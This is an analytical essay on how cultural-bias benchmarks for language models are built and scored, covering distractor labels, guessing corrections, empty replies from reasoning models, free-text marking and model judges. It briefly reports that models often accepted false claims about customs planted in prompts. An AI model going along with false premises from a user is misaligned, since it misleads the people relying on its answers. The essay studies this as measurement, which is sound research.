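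Researchers have long used differential item functioning to compare translations. *Measurement Comparability of Reading in the English and French Canadian Populations* applied two such methods to an international reading test for schoolchildren, and four bilingual reviewers looked for the causes of any differences. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) made a similar comparison with language models. On average, 48.3% of the items in a multilingual maths test and 31.8% of those in the MMLU knowledge test worked differently from the English versions. On those items, the chance of a correct answer shifted by roughly 38 percentage points. These results only cover whether answers were right or wrong, so they don't show whether the models also chose different distractors.

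For a cultural test, the groups could be models from different companies. In the choice model, each group gets its own $b$, and anything that makes an option equally attractive to both groups cancels out when the groups are compared. The comparison of GLM and Claude on TreeProbe used the same logic, though a proper analysis would also adjust for GLM's higher accuracy. Such a comparison would miss any lean the two models share, because that lean would cancel out along with the effect of the wording.

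This correction is even more important for Llama's results on AfriNORM, because Llama was much less accurate in Yorùbá than in English. A direct comparison of its errors in the two languages would mix the effect of the language with the effect of a large difference in ability.

### The controls that cultural tests use

Of these reasons, the cultural tests have controlled best for the position of the options. CCD-Bench puts every culture's answer in every position equally often, *DiSCo* uses four option orders per question, and TreeProbe and *ADAGE* shuffle the options. Gali and colleagues don't mention shuffling for AfriNORM.

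Plausibility has had less attention. AMAMMERE has ratings from people in both countries, and Llama3-70B showed no lean when given only the options, but AMAMMERE's local distractors are implausible by design. *ADAGE* excludes distractors too close in meaning to the correct proverb and adds a distractor from an unrelated group to every question, which gives a useful baseline for weak options. However, it labels its distractors by theme, not by culture, so it can't measure a cultural pull.

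Most studies don't control for who wrote the options. CCD-Bench does, by having one model write every answer, though that model may not write equally well for every culture. In TreeProbe, physicians from each medical tradition wrote that tradition's options, so we can't separate the effect of their writing skill from the tested model's preference for a tradition.

None of these tests reports how common its options are in text or estimates how much culture affects the model's choice when the other influences are held fixed. AMAMMERE could add both without new questions because it already has the ratings.

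### If familiarity is the bias

A serious objection to controlling for familiarity is that a model may favour piggy banks because its training text contains so much about American life. If cultural bias arises this way, adjusting for prevalence removes the effect the test is meant to find. An American answer is also just as unhelpful to a Ghanaian user when word frequency is the cause.

Psychometricians face a similar choice when a second trait affects answers to a question. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* notes that the question may be worth keeping if that trait is part of what the test is meant to measure. Letter preference is clearly not part of cultural bias, and neither is the skill of whoever wrote the option, but familiarity may well be.

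The simplest approach is to estimate $b$ twice, with and without the prevalence scores. Suppose $b$ is 0.9 without them and 0.3 with them. The model then has about 2.5 times the odds of choosing an American option over an unmarked one that Ghanaians find equally plausible, which is what matters to users. If the two options are also equally common in text, the factor falls to about 1.35. Most of the preference for American options would then come from exposure, and more Ghanaian training text would be a sensible remedy to try.

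A finer method would measure how often each option appears in text from its own culture. A piggy bank may be as common in American writing as a milk tin is in Ghanaian writing, even though there is far more American writing. Adjusting for this local frequency would remove the advantage that an everyday object has over an obscure one, but keep the advantage that American objects gain from the larger amount of American text. The method would need a large collection of Ghanaian writing, and the cultures that most need such a test often have the least text online.

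## Few errors in multiple choice, many in free writing

A score based on wrong answers needs enough of them, and strong models give very few. A model that is right 99% of the time on 296 questions makes about three errors. If one distractor in three is Western, a model that errs at random will choose the Western option in at least two of those three errors 26% of the time, and in all three 4% of the time, so even the most lopsided result would be fairly weak evidence. If 60% of a model's errors were Western, it would take about 15 errors to make chance an unlikely explanation, and a model with 99% accuracy would have to answer about 1,500 questions to make that many.

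This is true of CAB-Igbo, the benchmark that *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* introduced in October 2026. Its 296 questions cover family, festivals, food, funerals, proverbs and etiquette among the Igbo of southern Nigeria. One asks how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five parts. Each question is available in English and Igbo and has three wrong answers, each with one of four labels.

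| Label | What the wrong answer does | Number | Share of distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western default | Explains the custom through Western assumptions such as individualism | 292 | 33% |
| Shallow description | Recognises the surface of a custom and misses its meaning | 256 | 29% |
| Ethnolinguistic substitution | Puts a Yorùbá or Hausa custom in place of the Igbo one | 174 | 20% |
| Pan-African generalisation | Relies on a broad African stereotype | 166 | 19% |

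For example, the Western distractor for the proverb about sharing resources replaces the family hierarchy with individualism. With labels like these, CAB-Igbo could distinguish a Western bias from confusion with a neighbouring people. But the paper reports only accuracy, not how often models chose each type of distractor.

For the English questions there would be little to report. The table converts the published accuracies into errors per 296 questions.

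| Model | All in English | Igbo question, English instructions | All in Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 29 | 26 |
| AfriqueQwen 14B | 1 | 28 | 76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 | 25 | 160 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 118 | 144 |

These are averages over eleven versions of the prompt, ten of which told the model to answer as a particular person, such as a widow from Ebonyi State. The extra versions don't solve the problem, because Gemini's 26 or so errors over all eleven English versions may come from the same two or three questions.

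The Igbo questions produce more errors, though some of these are weak evidence about culture. Llama 3.3 70B made 25 errors when only the question was in Igbo and 160 when the instructions were too. The questions were the same, so most of the extra errors probably came from misreading the instructions, which a linguist later found had minor phrasing problems. The middle column is the most promising. If Western answers made up more than half of GPT-4o mini's 29 errors, that would be hard to attribute to chance, and the researchers could calculate the share from the responses they already have.

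### Empty replies

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* gives GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, low scores on CAB-Igbo, 73.0% in English and 12.9% on Igbo questions with English instructions, but it counts empty responses as wrong. GPT-OSS 20B is a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the researchers limited each multiple-choice response to 300 tokens, including the reasoning. The model used all 300 tokens and returned nothing in 11,826 of 19,536 responses.

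When the model did answer, it was right 97.0% of the time. By a rough calculation for the original order of the options, about 6,000 responses count as errors, but the model chose a distractor in only about 115 of them. If all 6,000 were used as the denominator, the Western share would be at most 2%, even if every chosen distractor were Western.

The 97.0% may overstate the model's performance, since the questions it answered within the limit were probably the easier ones. The larger GPT-OSS 120B also reached the limit before answering in 5,640 responses. The researchers asked it those questions again with a limit of 4,000 tokens, and it answered every one. They couldn't do the same for the 20B model because the provider had stopped offering it on that service, and they draw no conclusions about its cultural knowledge.

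### The same questions without options

The researchers also gave the models 59 of the questions without answer options and asked for an explanation in two to four sentences. A native-speaking linguist rated the explanations from 0 to 2 on several scales, including cultural accuracy. GPT-4o mini had chosen the right option for 87.0% of these questions, counting all three language versions, but only 2.3% of its explanations were fully correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash had chosen the right option for 97.2%, and 26.0% of its explanations were fully correct. No other model gave fully correct explanations more than 4.5% of the time.

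Part of this large gap must come from the marking. Full marks required an answer that was completely accurate and specific to the culture, and the guidelines told the rater to give the lower score when in doubt. The scale has a middle score for partly accurate or superficial answers, but the published averages imply that the rater gave it to only 3 of GPT-4o mini's 177 answers and 2 of Gemini's. In practice the marking was pass or fail, and nearly all the answers failed. The rater also gave identical scores for accuracy and cultural richness on all 1,415 answers, apparently making one judgement and entering it twice. The researchers argue that an inaccurate answer can't be rich, which is reasonable, but an accurate answer can still be thin.

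With only one rater, we can't tell how much a second Igbo speaker would have disagreed. The models are also old. Strict marking is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the multiple-choice scores also look too high. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, answered 96.3% of the English questions correctly. Either it knows Igbo culture very well or many of the wrong options are easy to reject. The second is more likely, given the wording of the proverb's Western distractor.

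The rater also labelled the faults in each explanation, using labels that included all four of CAB-Igbo's distractor types. The first label was hallucination (invented content) for 93% of the English answers, and 4% were correct. At most 3% therefore had a Western default as their main fault, although the rater could add further labels and Western default was the third most common overall. A multiple-choice test has no option for the invented content found in most of the free answers.

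The difference between languages also depended on the format. Gemini's multiple-choice accuracy was slightly lower in Igbo than in English, but its average score for accurate explanations was higher, at 0.78 out of 2 in Igbo and 0.24 in English.

### Fewer hints, short answers

CAB-Igbo removed the options and asked for an explanation at the same time, so one can't separate the effects of the two changes. *MyCulture* (Hew, Low and colleagues, 2025) made a smaller change. Its Malay-language test of Malaysian culture has 1,326 questions in two forms. In one example, the model reads four statements about food, such as "satay comes from Thailand". The closed form offers four combinations to choose from ("I and III", "II and IV" and so on), and the other form asks the model to list every correct statement. Other questions ask it to match items or put them in order.

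GPT-4o fell from 67.9% to 38.4%, and the 14 models lost between 17 and 43 points. The second form still shows the model all the statements, so it isn't free writing, although Hew and colleagues call it open-ended. With four statements there are 15 possible selections, so the chance of guessing correctly also falls from 25% to about 7%, and it is lower still for matching and ordering. After the standard correction for guessing, GPT-4o's loss shrinks from 29 points to roughly 19 to 23.

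The scoring also gives credit only when a model judges all four statements correctly. A model that judges each statement correctly 80% of the time will get all four right only 41% of the time, which is close to GPT-4o's score. Formatting also affected the score of MaLLaM Small, a Malaysian model, which got 19.5% in the second form but 38.3% when it had to follow a fixed output format. Much of its 42-point loss was therefore unrelated to its knowledge of Malaysia.

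*MSQA*, from July 2026, asks for a short answer without offering options. It has 1,064 questions in 11 languages and tests much newer models than CAB-Igbo does.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No definite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 29.6% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 43.2% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50.4% | 48.0% | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 21.7% | 38.8% |

Errors are common again. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 21 models, gave about 315 wrong answers per run. The researchers made the questions hard by reviewing and often revising those that other models answered too easily, so these rates don't show how often users get wrong answers. Claude gave the fewest wrong answers of any model because it so often declined to commit itself, a tendency that forced choice hides.

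According to *MSQA*, a model often gets the broad region or topic right but gives a "globally more familiar substitute". Such substitutes would show the lean toward dominant cultures that marked distractors are meant to catch, but *MSQA* doesn't count them. Its largest error type, with 47.3% of wrong answers, is misidentifying a practice, belief or symbol, which would include confusing two local customs. The researchers also assigned the error types from the question and its correct answer, without using the model's answer. This would explain why the mix of errors is much the same for every model.

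To find out how many wrong answers were globally familiar, someone would have to read them and record where each came from. Even then, nobody could calculate what share to expect by chance, because the possible wrong answers are unlimited. The best available comparison would be between models, or between a model's errors and those of people from another region.

### Whether a lean carries over into writing

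Users who ask for advice don't usually supply a list of answers, so a cultural bias found in multiple choice matters most if it also appears in free text. *The Culture Within* allows a partial check of whether it does. Its 9,261 scenarios come from guides to the customs of 75 countries. In one, a guest at a party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. The model either chooses between opening it right away and setting it aside, which is the documented custom, or gives advice in its own words.

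When the prompt left out the country, the models did better on customs from five English-speaking countries than on those from the other 70. The table shows this Anglophone advantage in percentage points. When a question has only two options, the standard correction for guessing doubles the gap, as the middle column shows.

| Model | Two options | Corrected for guessing | Free advice |
|---|---|---|---|
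| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.9 | 15.8 | 21.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −1.4 | −2.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 11.2 | 22.4 | 23.6 |

Guessing could account for most of the difference between the formats for Llama and Qwen, but it can't for Gemma. Gemma showed no Anglophone advantage in multiple choice and the largest advantage of the three models in free writing. A multiple-choice test would have missed a bias that Gemma's users would encounter.

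Gemma chose the documented custom 78% of the time without being given the country, so the options may have hinted at the answer if one behaviour sounded more like something a guide would mention. The wrong option is also only the reverse of the custom, and may not be the practice of any culture. Three models and one such result are too few to establish how often a lean disappears in multiple choice, but that result shows that a model can show no lean there and still show one in free writing.

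Some of the free replies that failed were incomplete rather than wrong. When the prompt named no country, 17–27% of all replies counted as partly aligned, because they left out the custom or mentioned it as only one possibility. For example, advice to "thank the guest warmly" would fail even though it is not specifically American or Indonesian.

The researchers also produced many more errors by naming the country and adding a false statement about its customs, for example that Indonesians open presents at once. The share of free replies that matched the real custom fell to 18% for Llama, 16% for Gemma and 43% for Qwen. These errors do not necessarily reflect missing knowledge. On the scenarios that Llama had answered correctly when given only the country's name, it resisted the false statement just 25.5% of the time. This rose to 88.9% when the researchers blocked the model's internal access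 to the statement.

So a model can answer wrongly because it accepts a false claim in the prompt, rather than from ignorance or cultural preference. But the models rejected false statements about English-speaking countries 8 to 17 points more often than those about other countries. A test could use this difference to look for bias in models that answer plain questions correctly. If a model more readily accepts a false claim that Ghanaians save coins in piggy banks than a false claim that Americans use susu boxes, it may have a cultural preference. Unequal knowledge of the two countries could produce the same result, so the test would need customs on which the model's knowledge is equal.

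*TreeProbe* could have compared the two formats more directly, because it has 1,430 open questions as well as multiple-choice ones. The open questions ask for the cause of a disease, a diagnosis or a full treatment plan, and GPT-5.4 marked the answers. The highest average score was 0.47 out of 1 without an example and 0.55 with one. Most models wrote fluent Tibetan, scoring 0.83 to 0.89 for language, but they scored between 0.20 and 0.50 for content.

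GPT-5.4 also had instructions to label each faulty answer as drifting toward Chinese medicine, drifting toward biomedicine or confused within Tibetan medicine. These labels match the three types of distractor, so they could be used to check whether GLM, which leaned toward Chinese medicine in its multiple-choice answers, did the same in writing. The paper analyzes bias only in multiple choice and doesn't report the labels. They would need careful interpretation, because GPT-5.4 was instructed to prefer a drift label when an answer showed both substantial drift and confusion within Tibetan medicine.

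CAB-Igbo also has matching labels in both formats, but each of the stronger models would make about one multiple-choice error or fewer in English on its 59 open questions.

### Who marks the writing

A program can mark multiple-choice answers, but free text needs a reader, and researchers increasingly use another language model for this. In CAB-Igbo, Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the other seven models' explanations on the same scales as the linguist. Their average scores for language quality were close, at 1.58 and 1.49 out of 2. For cultural accuracy, Gemini gave 0.57 on average and the linguist 0.05. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* concludes that automated judges fail on cultural depth. Gemini's scores were probably too high, but the linguist's unusually strict marking must account for some of the gap, and measuring how much would require more raters.

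Longer texts are even harder to judge. *JuICE* (2026) collected 1,050 stories, ideas and pieces of advice that models had written for users in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, and had local people mark the cultural and linguistic errors. In one story set in Bangladesh, a character goes to a coffee shop. Bangladesh has coffee shops, so the sentence isn't false, but local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. The automated judges, which included Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each found at most 48% of the errors that people had found.

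| Test | What the judge had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *MSQA* | Check a reply for one short known answer | Agreed with people on 98% of replies |
| *The Culture Within* | Compare advice with a documented custom | Agreed on about 86%, and was usually the stricter when they differed |
| *TreeProbe* | Rate fidelity to Tibetan medicine | Correlation of 0.35 with experts, who correlated at 0.42 with one another |
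| *JuICE* | Find the errors in a long text | Found at most 48% of those that people found |

The judges did best where the reply was short and they had a definite answer to compare it with, which is also where free text is most like multiple choice. Even then, the reference answer has to be correct. One of the sample questions in *MSQA* asks when Brazil became a united kingdom with Portugal, and the paper gives the answer as 1916 instead of 1815. If the dataset has the same error, every model that gave the correct date was marked wrong.

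For measuring bias, which errors judges miss matters as much as how many they miss. In *JuICE*, the six best judges found 38–69% of factual errors about a culture but only 19–31% of the places where a text left out something essential. A judge that considers a coffee shop normal will not mark it as an error, so the error count will not reflect the bias that the judge shares with the writer. Explaining the types of error and giving examples raised the share that Gemma 4 31B found only from 34% to 39%.

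Free text can also supply better multiple-choice questions. Researchers could collect answers that several models write, ask local people which are wrong and how plausible each wrong one is, and use those as distractors. A question about where two friends in a Bangladeshi town usually meet would then offer "a coffee shop" alongside "a roadside tea stall". Models would probably make more errors than they do on CAB-Igbo's English questions, and a program could count them. But the local distractors would have to come from the same models, because other models may tend to choose model-written options, whatever culture those options belong to.
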